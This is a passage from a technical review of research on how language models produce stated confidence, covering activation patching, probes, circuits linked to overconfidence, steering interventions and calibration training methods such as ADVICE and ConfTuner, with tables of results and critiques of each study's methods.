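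The position before the answer can hold more information in other tasks. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma questions with four listed options. A probe just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence. By then the model has read every option, so it can begin evaluating them before it commits to one. A probe at the end of the question, before the options, explained almost nothing. This suggests that stated confidence did not come from the question alone, although the difficulty of a multiple-choice question also depends on its options.

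### Other prompts and models

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main experiments with a scale from 0 to 100, the mathematics dataset BigMath, MMLU, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from another company. The line break again affected confidence and the control token did not. Steering had a weaker effect in Qwen. On MMLU, where Gemma gave mostly high ratings, swaps raised low confidence more than they lowered high confidence.

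They also tested Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, which rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain". Restoring the line break recovered a substantial part of its confidence, and swaps moved ratings towards the donor's. But replacing the line break with an average had no effect. Probes found information about confidence throughout the trace, with more towards the end, and the last token of the trace held about as much as the line break. The colon could therefore get the same information from the trace.

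In the patching test on Magistral, Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the question, the trace and the answer together. The recovered confidence could come from any of the three, so this replication supports cached retrieval but doesn't show that the cached signal depends on the answer.

Redundant routes are a general problem for such experiments. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a successful patch identifies one sufficient point of control, and that other components may work equally well. The experiments therefore don't show that the line break is the place where confidence is stored.

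The route may also change with the prompt, but Kumaran and colleagues did not test small rewordings or instructions to sound more or less certain. *DualStake* (2026) studied research agents based on Qwen2.5-7B that also rate their evidence after each search. Inserting the average activation from correctly answered cases at this earlier stage changed the agents' later confidence in their answers, generally by more than inserting an activation from a random case. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the model version without instruction training. An agent that has already rated its evidence may therefore base its final confidence partly on an internal state from before it answered.

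### Detecting wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues found that the circuit behind inflated confidence responds to the answer the model commits to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. Kumaran and colleagues' error-detection study comes closer to testing whether the model actually assesses its answer's correctness. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence. In a new prompt, it saw each answer again, judged it correct or incorrect with a single letter, and could then give a second answer.

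Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The study summarizes this ability as

d′ = z(share of correct answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal distribution. A model that endorses right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, and Gemma's was 1.67. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities could not predict which ones Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of about 0.5. Stated confidence could, with an AUROC above 0.7. On a first-order account based on token probabilities, there is no reason to expect this difference.

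The study also includes an answer swap. For each of 1,929 questions, GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers of decreasing plausibility, which the prompt attributed to "the candidate" instead of Gemma.

| Answer shown | Endorsed | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong | 31% | 0.31 |
| On topic but clearly wrong | 11% | 0.12 |
| Unrelated | 2% | 0.06 |

The questions were the same in every row, so the differences come from the answers. Gemma had far less confidence in plausible wrong answers than Kim and Kang's models, which gave such answers an average confidence of 0.761. Gemma is larger, but it could also answer most of these questions correctly, whereas the smaller models usually could not. Presenting the answers as someone else's may have lowered its confidence further.

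A probe on activations at the line break predicted Gemma's verdict on its own wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of stated confidence and token probabilities. These activations came before the instruction to check the answer, which means that much of the verdict was already in place by then. Among wrong answers that Gemma went on to change, a similar probe weakly predicted whether the new answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.614, while stated confidence was close to chance at 0.524.

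Kumaran and colleagues then repeated the patching experiment with error detection as the outcome. Replacing the answer with average values reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09 on a set of 1,000 questions. Restoring a single activation had the following effects:

| Restored position | Best layer | d′ | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last answer token | 15 | 1.23 | about 100% |
| Line break after the answer | 30 | 0.89 | about 74% |
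| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 | about 107% |

A recovery in d′ is better evidence that the model assessed its answer than a recovery in average confidence. If the signal only indicated that an answer was present, the model would endorse right and wrong answers at the same rate, and d′ would stay at zero. Restoring the line break brought back most of the difference between the two rates.

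Replacing only the line break's activation with an average hardly changed d′ at any layer. Replacing only the last answer token's activation reduced d′ to −0.21 at layer 22. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 with only the last answer token replaced and 0.31 with both replaced. The two positions apparently carry overlapping information, so one can substitute for the other. The result for the last answer token is harder to interpret, because replacing its activation removes both the answer and any judgement of it.

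The probe's signal might still reflect the difficulty of the question. To check, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and used the share of correct ones to measure how reliably Gemma could answer it. They trained a second probe to predict this share, and its direction was nearly orthogonal to that of the error-detection probe, with a cosine similarity of 0.007. They take this as confirmation that the error signal is not a stand-in for difficulty.

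The cosine is weaker evidence than it seems. Two random directions in a 5,376-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in magnitude, and probes with unrelated directions can still give correlated scores when the activations themselves are correlated. A more convincing analysis used the share of correct samples, stated confidence and Gemma's verdict to predict whether Gemma would change its answer. Adding the line-break probe raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958. The activations at the line break therefore contain information about the particular answer beyond the question's difficulty.

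Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same overall pattern, with a d′ of 1.63. Gemma did worse on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like SNLI. Its d′ was 0.53 on pairs whose correct label was "neutral", the only ones with enough variation to analyse.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

In the study with four listed options, Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether confidence affects what a model does. They added a fifth option to decline to answer, and steered Gemma 3 27B at the last token of the prompt. They derived the steering direction from the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

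They then used mediation analysis to ask how steering had this effect. One possible mediator was a shift in confidence from abstaining to answering. The other was a change of policy, meaning how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence. With X for the strength of steering, M₁ and M₂ for the mediators and Y for abstention, the equations are

M₁ = a₁X + error

M₂ = a₂X + error

logit P(Y = 1) = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂

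The products a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ are the indirect effects, and c′ is the direct effect. The total effect was −0.82, with indirect effects of −0.55 through confidence and −0.22 through policy. Kumaran and colleagues report these indirect effects as 67.1% and 26.2% of the total.

The percentages are not shares of a whole, because the three effects, including a remaining direct effect of −0.32, add up to −1.09 instead of −0.82. The researchers explain that the logit makes the equation nonlinear, so the effects need not add up to the total. The effect through confidence would be about half of the three effects' sum.

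The choice of mediator also makes a large indirect effect likely. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained when the fifth option was more probable than each of the other four. The confidence mediator was almost exactly the change in the difference between the fifth option's probability and the others'. Finding that steering affects abstention through this mediator is therefore close to finding that the model abstains when abstaining becomes its most probable response. The researchers also steered the model, recorded how the mediator changed, and inferred its effect by regression, whereas in activation patching the experimenter sets the mediator directly.

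The confidence in this analysis was a rescaled answer probability, not stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues examined stated confidence separately in GPT-4o, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen. In all four, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for answer probability and question difficulty. It was worse than answer probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and the two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. This evidence is observational because the researchers did not intervene on stated confidence or on the line break after the answer to see whether abstention would change.

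## The components that write high confidence

The patching experiments on Gemma 3 27B traced a route from the answer to the written rating. Zhao and colleagues looked more narrowly at which parts of two smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, raise the stated confidence when the model is confidently wrong. They used MMLU and two sets of free-form factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen. Each model answered a question, then gave its confidence from 0 to 99 in a second step.

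### Inserting the true answer

The model answered "architect" to a PopQA question about Henry Feilden's occupation. The correct answer is "politician". Zhao and colleagues replaced "architect" with "politician" in the model's own turn, a method they call truth injection. Earlier answer swaps compared whole distributions of scores, but tracing components requires a single number that responds smoothly to small internal changes.

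They built that number from logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. The target-set logit difference, or TSLD, is the average logit of some high confidence scores minus the average logit of some low ones:

TSLD = (1/|H|) Σ_{c∈H} logit(c₁) − (1/|L|) Σ_{c∈L} logit(c₁)

H contains the scores 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, and L contains the scores 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The first token of score c is c₁. Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits, so for this model the TSLD compares the digits 7, 8 and 9 with 0, 1, 2 and 3.

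A difference between two logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Qwen's average TSLD on the PopQA cases was 10.05, which makes a typical high score about 23,000 times as probable as a typical low one. The effect of inserting the truth is

ΔTSLD = TSLD(true answer) − TSLD(model's wrong answer)

On PopQA, this change correlated with the change in the written score at 0.815 for Qwen and 0.734 for Llama, so it is a reasonable stand-in for stated confidence.

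Inserting the truth did not always lower the TSLD. Zhao and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into three groups by whether the TSLD fell sharply, rose sharply, or barely moved. They looked for the responsible components only in the first group, because opposite effects would cancel out in an average. The results may therefore not apply to the other two groups.

### From two runs to a list of components

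The components are the model's attention heads and its MLP blocks, which do the separate processing at each position. An edge is a connection through which the output of one component reaches the input of another. Qwen has 527,743 edges in this analysis and Llama has 693,267. Activation patching on each of them would require a separate run per edge and example, so Zhao and colleagues used a faster estimate called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It works as follows:

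1. Run the model on the prompt with its wrong answer and on the prompt with the true answer, and save every component's output in both runs.
2. For each edge, calculate how much the sending component's output differs between the runs.
3. Measure how strongly the TSLD responds to a small change in the receiving component's input. Repeat this at five points on the path between the two runs and take the average.
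4. Multiply the difference by the average response.

If a component's output differs by 2 and the TSLD rises by 0.3 per unit of change, the edge scores 0.6. The averaging in the third step accounts for components where a small change has no effect, even though turning the component off would have a large one.

The highest-scoring edges accounted for most of the effect. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the top 2,000 to 3,000, they recovered over 70% of the TSLD difference between the two runs, and the share levelled off above 85% as they kept more. Removing the top 3,000, which are less than 0.6% of Qwen's edges and less than 0.5% of Llama's, cut TSLD by 74% to 79% across the four combinations of model and dataset they tested. For Qwen on PopQA, TSLD fell from 10.05 to 2.13.

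The researchers then added up the edge scores for each component. Qwen's top ten were almost all MLP blocks in the last third of the network. In Llama, two attention heads in the middle layers ranked highly along with several MLP blocks, but the earliest of these blocks had no effect when the researchers replaced their activations one at a time. At least eight of the top ten components on PopQA were also in the top ten on each of the other datasets.

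Whether this circuit is compact depends on the unit counted. Its three thousand edges are almost five for every attention head and MLP block in Qwen, and the ten highest-ranked components on PopQA include eight of the twelve MLP blocks in the last third of the network. Position explains part of this ranking, because the last MLP block writes directly into the model's output and so is involved in almost any change to it.

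Circuits found this way can also be unstable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly resampled the examples for three standard language tasks and searched for the circuit again each time, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. On average, two such circuits shared 56% of their combined edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a variant of the method that gives more consistent circuits.

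Eight shared components out of ten is an overlap of 67% by the same measure, although whole components are much coarser than edges and should agree more easily. Zhao and colleagues also tested three rewordings of the confidence request. Six to eight of the top ten components stayed the same, but the average ΔTSLD varied with the wording, from −3.35 to −10.63.

### Four replacements for one wrong answer

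Truth injection changes more than the answer's truth. "Politician" also differs from "architect" in meaning, wording and length, and the model did not generate it. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried four replacements on Qwen2.5-3B with PopQA and repeated the circuit search with each.

| Replacement | Example for "architect" | Average ΔTSLD | Top-ten components shared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
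| True answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Another accepted form of the true answer | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

All four lowered confidence by about the same amount. A drop of 8.50 from the starting TSLD of 10.05 reduces the advantage of a typical high score from about 23,000:1 to about 5:1. The model became far less confident in "politician" than in "architect", but its confidence in "priest" fell almost as much, and the same components were responsible.

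Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components write confidence in the answer the model committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. On this reading, Qwen was confident in "architect" because it was Qwen's answer, and the components would not have given any other answer the same support.

The result is also clear evidence that stated confidence depends on the answer, because the preference for high scores nearly disappeared when only the answer changed. Seo and colleagues found almost no such dependence in two larger models, but they averaged over all pairs of answers, including many pairs that the models may have treated as equally credible.

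### Commitment or mistaken belief

The way Zhao and colleagues selected their cases limits this conclusion. Suppose that inserting the truth lowered the TSLD by 8 in 40 out of 100 cases, raised it by 8 in another 40, and left it unchanged in the remaining 20. The average effect would be zero, but a researcher who kept only the first 40 would report a drop of 8. Zhao and colleagues' cases are all like those first 40, so the large drop for the true answer follows from the selection, and the drop for its synonym is unsurprising. The last two rows are the informative ones, because the researchers didn't select cases by how the model reacted to "priest" or "board game".

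Those two rows fit another explanation equally well. If Qwen's stored information links Feilden to architecture, and Qwen checks each answer against that information, it would lower its confidence in "politician", "priest" and "board game" alike. Its confidence would then depend on its assessment of the answer, although that assessment would rest on a false belief. The control can't distinguish a model that does this from one that favours its own answers.

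Every replacement appeared in the model's own turn, so if confidence follows the committed answer, Qwen must be responding to how well the text matches what it would have said. Replacing "architect" with a paraphrase such as "designer of buildings" would be one way to examine this. If confidence stayed high, it would depend on the answer's meaning, but if it fell, familiar wording would be part of the explanation, as in Kim and Kang's finding that models preferred the standard form of a correct answer to an alternative form.

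A model's commitment and belief differ when it produces one answer but rates another more highly on inspection. Such cases are in the group that Zhao and colleagues excluded and call "truth recognition", where inserting the correct answer raised confidence. When they searched for this group's circuit in the same way, they found a different set of components, dominated by attention heads, that included none of the original top ten.

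They take the lack of overlap as confirmation that the first circuit is specific to overconfidence, but it also means their conclusion doesn't describe the model's confidence as a whole. Replacing Qwen's wrong answer with the right one sometimes raised its confidence, which a pure preference for its own answers would not do. These increases may not all reflect knowledge of the truth, though. A replacement could also raise confidence because it is more familiar or fits the question's format better. Running the four-way control on this group would help distinguish these explanations.

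The evidence also comes from small models. Zhao and colleagues repeated the search on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and again found late MLP blocks. Nine of the top ten were the same for PopQA and NQOpen. However, the four-way control covers only the 3-billion-parameter Qwen on one dataset.

Kumaran's study of commitment tests a related idea in larger models. It includes four reasoning models, among them a preview of Google's Gemini Flash 3 and the open model Kimi K2 Think. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would later stand by its answer than of whether the answer was correct. The median difference in AUROC was 0.16.

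Stated confidence can predict a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness, even if it is purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 70%, its confidence will match its decisions perfectly but the truth only roughly. To address this, Kumaran took four models without extended reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the models' decisions (median AUROC 0.64), but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

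Probes gave a similar result. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied right after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of about 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

Part of these models' stated confidence is therefore closely related to their later decisions but barely related to the truth. Mistaken belief could also explain this. A model convinced that Feilden was an architect would state high confidence and stand by the answer. Token probabilities may not capture all of that conviction, so removing their influence doesn't remove the belief.

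### High confidence as the default

Saying that a circuit "writes" high confidence suggests that the model would be less confident without it. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) found almost the reverse in Qwen3-4B. They used 450 short stories, such as one in which a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case. If the story rules out the white and black cases, the stamp must be in the yellow one. If it rules out only the black case, the model should express doubt.

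The model handled the certain stories well. On the uncertain ones, it wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it could use words such as "might", in 27% when it could say "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

Mazzaccara and colleagues examined the model using transcoders, networks that approximate what an MLP block does with a small number of active features at a time. Suppressing the 20 features most closely tied to uncertainty reduced correct expressions of doubt from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the 20 features tied to certainty left the model certain in every case. They conclude that certainty is the default, supported by many shared features, and that a small set of dedicated features overrides it when the prompt calls for doubt.

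Zhao and colleagues' results can fit this account. They tested single components by replacing each one's activation with its activation from the run with the inserted answer, in which the model stated low confidence. This removes whatever supported high confidence, but it also adds whatever signalled doubt. The same components could therefore be where a signal of doubt about an answer normally overrides a default of high confidence. Replacing their activations with neutral ones, from prompts where the model states moderate confidence, would help to separate these two effects.

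Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 errors in the version with words and 30 of 82 in the version with "I don't know". It corrected only 1 of 241 in the version with scores, where the model gave the top score an average probability of 0.95. So an intervention that works on doubt expressed in words may have almost no effect on a written number. The score version also didn't include an answer for the model to rate, so it measured confidence before any answer was given.

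### Stated confidence and internal accuracy signals

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for a mismatch between what a model reports and what its activations contain. They had Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B each answer every question 50 times. They then trained one probe on each model's activations to predict the share of correct answers, and a second to predict the confidence the model stated for the same question.

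In the base version of Qwen, before instruction training, the first probe's output correlated with the model's actual accuracy at 0.80. On unseen questions, the two probes explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence. Their directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer.

Two directions with a low cosine could still share information, so Miao and Ungar also removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. A new confidence probe still had 96% to 99% of the original predictive power. They conclude that the model has the information it needs to report its confidence well but doesn't use it when writing the number.

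In the study with four listed options, Kumaran and colleagues found a similar separation between stated confidence and rescaled answer probabilities in Gemma 3 27B. Activations just before the answer explained a further 27% of the variation in stated confidence after accounting for answer probability, and a further 45% of the variation in answer probability after accounting for stated confidence.

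Miao and Ungar's gap between confidence and accuracy, however, depends only on the question. They prompt the model to estimate how likely it is to solve a problem, without solving it. They measure accuracy as a single number per question, the success rate over 50 attempts. Both measures concern P(correct | q), the chance of success before an answer exists. A model that closed this gap could still give the same confidence to the answers "architect" and "politician".

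They also report a "reasoning contamination effect". When the prompt asked only for confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy had a cosine similarity of up to +0.26. When it asked for both confidence and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They suggest that solving the problem interferes with assessing it. But the second prompt asked for the confidence first, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written either. The reversal is therefore an effect of being told to solve the problem, not of the reasoning itself.

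In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied doubt in the wording of an answer, such as "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" instead of "Bournemouth". They used another language model to score how doubtful each answer sounded. They then took a model's average activations on questions it answered with doubt and subtracted its average on questions it answered with certainty. Adding the resulting direction made answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction found on one set of trivia questions also worked on two others.

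They compared this expressed doubt with semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers to a question differ in meaning. If ten sampled answers are all versions of "Bournemouth", the entropy is zero. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.05 to 0.59, depending on the dataset. In Llama-3.1-70B it was higher, at 0.49 to 0.71, so the mismatch may shrink with scale.

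Ji and colleagues took their direction from the last token of the question, and semantic entropy is also a property of the question. The direction can control how certain an answer sounds, but like Miao and Ungar's probes, it does not show whether the model has assessed its answer.

### What better calibration proves

All three groups used what they found to improve the model's reports. Zhao and colleagues tried two interventions on their top ten components. Mean ablation replaces each component's output with its average from the prompts containing the true answer. Steering subtracts part of the average difference between the two kinds of prompt:

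h_new = h − α · average(h_wrong − h_true)

Here h is the component's output at the last position of the prompt, and α sets the correction's strength. Every question received the same correction, including those the model had answered correctly. For Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 at α = 0.5. The gains were smaller on MMLU, where Qwen's ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.188 at best.

They compared these interventions with standard methods that adjust only the final confidence number. Platt scaling, for example, fits A and B to answers already marked right or wrong, then converts every confidence c to 1/(1 + e^−(Ac + B)).

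| Model and dataset | Original ECE | Platt scaling | Mean ablation | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.016 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.026 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.088 |

Platt scaling did better than steering in every row, even though the steering column reports the best result from several strengths. Zhao and colleagues present their interventions as a complement to methods like Platt scaling and do not claim the best calibration.

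The comparison matters for grounding because Platt scaling cannot make a report depend on the answer, since two answers with equal confidence before scaling still have equal confidence afterwards. As with the change of speaker, ECE can therefore fall a lot without any change in how the model assesses its answers. The interventions do show that the chosen components affect the reported confidence, which rescaling the output cannot do.

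Some of the improvement in calibration may have come from making confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Llama on PopQA, steering at α = 0.5 gave an ECE of 0.063 and a Brier score of 0.146. Mean ablation gave a lower ECE, 0.018, but a higher Brier score, 0.161. The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and poor separation, so separation probably got worse. Confidence scores that all lie close to the model's average accuracy would produce this pattern.

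Miao and Ungar's correction varies by question. Their probe first estimates the model's chance of success, and they then choose the steering strength that should make the model state that estimate. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These results confirm that the probe contains useful information and that steering can control the stated confidence. But the assessment comes from the probe, so printing the probe's estimate would give the user the same information. Because the probe reads the activations before the model starts to answer, its estimate is the same whichever answer follows.

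Ji and colleagues used an uncertainty direction to make the model express more doubt when it sounded certain but semantic entropy was high. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average rate of confidently stated wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3%, while correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4% and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. As a control, they replaced the direction with random vectors. On TriviaQA, one of the three datasets, the rate of confidently stated wrong answers fell from 23.3% to 19.0% with the uncertainty direction and to 20.1% with random vectors, so about three-quarters of the improvement there did not depend on the direction they had found. On the other two datasets, random vectors produced a little over a third of the improvement.

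## Training the report to depend on the answer

The swap test suggested that, before retraining, a model's stated confidence hardly depends on its answer. Seo and colleagues argue that this causes overconfidence. If so, training a model to make its confidence depend on its answer should also reduce its overconfidence. They tested this prediction on three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using a training method called ADVICE (Answer-Dependent Verbalized Confidence Estimation).

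### Two answers to every question

The training data come from 4,000 TriviaQA questions. Seo and colleagues kept the questions that each model answered correctly when it always wrote its most probable next token. They then sampled more varied responses to each question and paired the correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one. For a question about which state renewed Mike Tyson's boxing licence in 1998, they paired "Nevada" with "California". They obtained about 1,000 pairs each for Gemma and Llama and 2,000 for Mistral.

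Every question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so the question's difficulty cannot help the model predict whether the answer it is rating is right. A model that used only the question could do no better than state 50% both times.

Let P₁ and P₀ be the model's distributions over confidence scores for the right and the wrong answer, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the expected confidence under each, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the sum of four terms:

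language = −(1/n) Σₜ log P(xₜ | earlier text), over the n tokens xₜ of the right answer

divergence = max(0, 0.6 − JSD(P₁, P₀))

margin = max(0, 1 − (μ₁ − μ₀))

sum = |1 − (μ₁ + μ₀)|

The language term preserves the model's ability to answer questions. The divergence term penalizes similar confidence distributions for the two answers until their JSD reaches 0.6, out of a possible 0.693. This term doesn't depend on which answer gets the higher confidence, so a model could satisfy it by being more confident in the wrong one. The margin term favors higher confidence in the right answer. The sum term makes the two confidences add up to 1, since exactly one of the answers is right.

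A few invented cases on the scale from 0 to 9 show how the last three terms interact:

| Score for right answer | Score for wrong answer | Divergence | Margin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 5, equally likely | 4 or 5, equally likely | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 1.78 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |

### Confidence after training

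Gemma's ECE on MMLU fell from 0.210 to 0.056, although the training questions all came from TriviaQA. Its accuracy on MMLU rose by less than one percentage point, so better answers do not explain the improvement. Instructing the untrained model to consider its own answer left ECE at 0.210. The improvement also carried over to confidence formats not used in training. When Gemma stated its confidence as a percentage, its ECE on MMLU fell from 0.255 to 0.089.

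Seo and colleagues then checked whether the retrained models relied more on the answer. Before training, Llama and Mistral still reported high confidence when padding replaced the answer. After training, the same masking shifted their confidence towards the lowest scores, such as E, 0 and 1. Llama evidently treated the padding as a missing answer rather than a hidden one, since it answers over three-quarters of these trivia questions correctly and a hidden answer would probably have been right.

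The retrained models therefore state high confidence only when given an answer. But a model could pass this test by assigning low confidence to padding and high confidence to every plausible answer. Attention rollout from the confidence to the answer also increased, and in one example the answer token "Exile" rose from outside the ten largest attribution scores to third place. These measures are indirect. Repeating the answer swap on the retrained models would test the dependence directly, but Seo and colleagues do not report doing so.

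Training made calibration worse on one easy dataset, SciQ, whose science questions the models answer with over 90% accuracy. Gemma's ECE there rose from 0.049 to 0.142. Its average confidence also differed from its accuracy by 0.142. Confidence can't exceed an accuracy above 90% by that much, so Gemma had become underconfident. Half the answers in the training pairs were wrong, which may have taught it to expect more errors than it makes. Its AUROC on SciQ still rose from 0.503 to 0.726.

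### A method without the contrast

If the improvement depends on comparing two answers to the same question, a method that never compares them should do worse. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train a model on one answer at a time. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let wᵢ be the probability that the model writes score i on a scale from 0 to N. Their loss, the tokenized Brier score, is

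loss = Σᵢ wᵢ (y − i/N)²

Suppose the model writes 90% with probability 0.8 and 50% with probability 0.2. The loss is 0.058 if its answer is right and 0.698 if it is wrong. Li and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to put all the probability on the score closest to the true chance of being correct. Their proof conditions this chance on the question alone, so it would also hold for a report that ignores the answer. In practice, the model writes its confidence after its answer, so it can use both the question and the answer.

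Seo and colleagues compared the two methods:

| Model and dataset | ECE, untrained | ECE, ADVICE | ECE, ConfTuner | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, ADVICE | AUROC, ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.219 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.527 | 0.774 | 0.827 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 0.210 | 0.056 | 0.110 | 0.501 | 0.659 | 0.757 |
| Gemma, LogiQA | 0.391 | 0.119 | 0.184 | 0.509 | 0.578 | 0.714 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.328 | 0.145 | 0.081 | 0.516 | 0.747 | 0.803 |
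| Mistral, MMLU | 0.353 | 0.287 | 0.360 | 0.515 | 0.627 | 0.708 |
| Mistral, LogiQA | 0.518 | 0.356 | 0.248 | 0.521 | 0.593 | 0.631 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.169 | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.562 | 0.770 | 0.663 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.269 | 0.086 | 0.139 | 0.508 | 0.692 | 0.582 |
| Llama, LogiQA | 0.538 | 0.230 | 0.286 | 0.505 | 0.579 | 0.544 |

ADVICE usually had a lower ECE than ConfTuner on the two datasets that were new to it. But ConfTuner separated right answers from wrong ones better in all six comparisons on Gemma and Mistral. ADVICE did better only on Llama, where the comparison was less even because Seo and colleagues used a version of ConfTuner that its developers had already trained on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions. For the other two models, they trained ConfTuner on their own dataset. Combining the methods separated Gemma's right and wrong answers less well than ConfTuner alone, with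 a lower AUROC on all three datasets.

Good discrimination therefore does not require a loss that compares two answers. This weakens the claim that greater answer dependence explains the improvement, but does not refute it, because ConfTuner might also increase answer dependence. Seo and colleagues do not specify whether ConfTuner's training data included both answers in each pair. If it did, the data contrasted the two answers even though the loss did not compare them.

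Li and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much their method relies on the answer. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to state its confidence before answering, and averaged the AUROC over five datasets:

| Llama | Confidence before the answer | Confidence after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.595 | 0.592 |
| After ConfTuner | 0.643 | 0.674 |

Seeing the answer did not help the untrained model. After training, seeing the answer added 0.031, which suggests the model had learned to use its answer to some extent. But more than half of the total improvement was present before the model wrote an answer, so much of what it learned probably concerns the question. The true share could be larger, because the model had trained only with the answer first and was not used to giving its confidence before answering.

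Training may also have taught the model to report information it already had. When Li and colleagues left Llama unchanged and trained only a new output layer on its final activations, the average AUROC was 0.656, most of the way from 0.592 to 0.674.

### What the training pairs teach

The model also learns from ADVICE's pairs which answers are true. An improvement could therefore come from better judgements of truth or better use of existing judgements, not just from greater dependence on the answer. One control would be to train on pairs of wrong answers and push their confidence distributions apart, which would increase answer dependence without teaching the model anything about truth.

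A model could also take a shortcut on these pairs by learning to be confident in whatever it would normally answer, since the right answer is always its default and the wrong answer is one it gives only occasionally. The circuit that Zhao and colleagues found in smaller models depends on the answer the model has committed to but hardly on whether that answer is true, so making confidence depend on the answer may not be enough to fix overconfidence. Adding questions on which the default answer is wrong and a rarer one is right would remove this shortcut.

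Seo and colleagues also trained models with only some of the four loss terms, which helps to separate the explanations. The table gives ECE:

| Terms used | Gemma, TriviaQA | Gemma, MMLU | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.230 | 0.225 | 0.133 | 0.277 |
| Language, divergence | 0.086 | 0.132 | 0.062 | 0.205 |
| Language, margin | 0.168 | 0.219 | 0.174 | 0.282 |
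| Language, sum | 0.211 | 0.195 | 0.325 | 0.203 |
| Language, divergence, margin | 0.110 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 0.233 |
| Language, divergence, sum | 0.153 | 0.075 | 0.195 | 0.055 |
| Language, margin, sum | 0.209 | 0.197 | 0.310 | 0.151 |
| All four | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.104 | 0.086 |

The divergence term comes closest to requiring only that confidence depend on the answer, because it does not specify which answer deserves more confidence. Adding it to the language term lowered ECE in all four columns. In a separate test on TriviaQA, ECE also fell as Seo and colleagues raised the required divergence. These results are the best evidence for their causal claim.

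But a simpler explanation is that average confidence fell, which would reduce ECE by itself, as with the change of speaker. An untrained model gives nearly every answer a score close to the maximum, so its two distributions can move apart only if at least one moves down.

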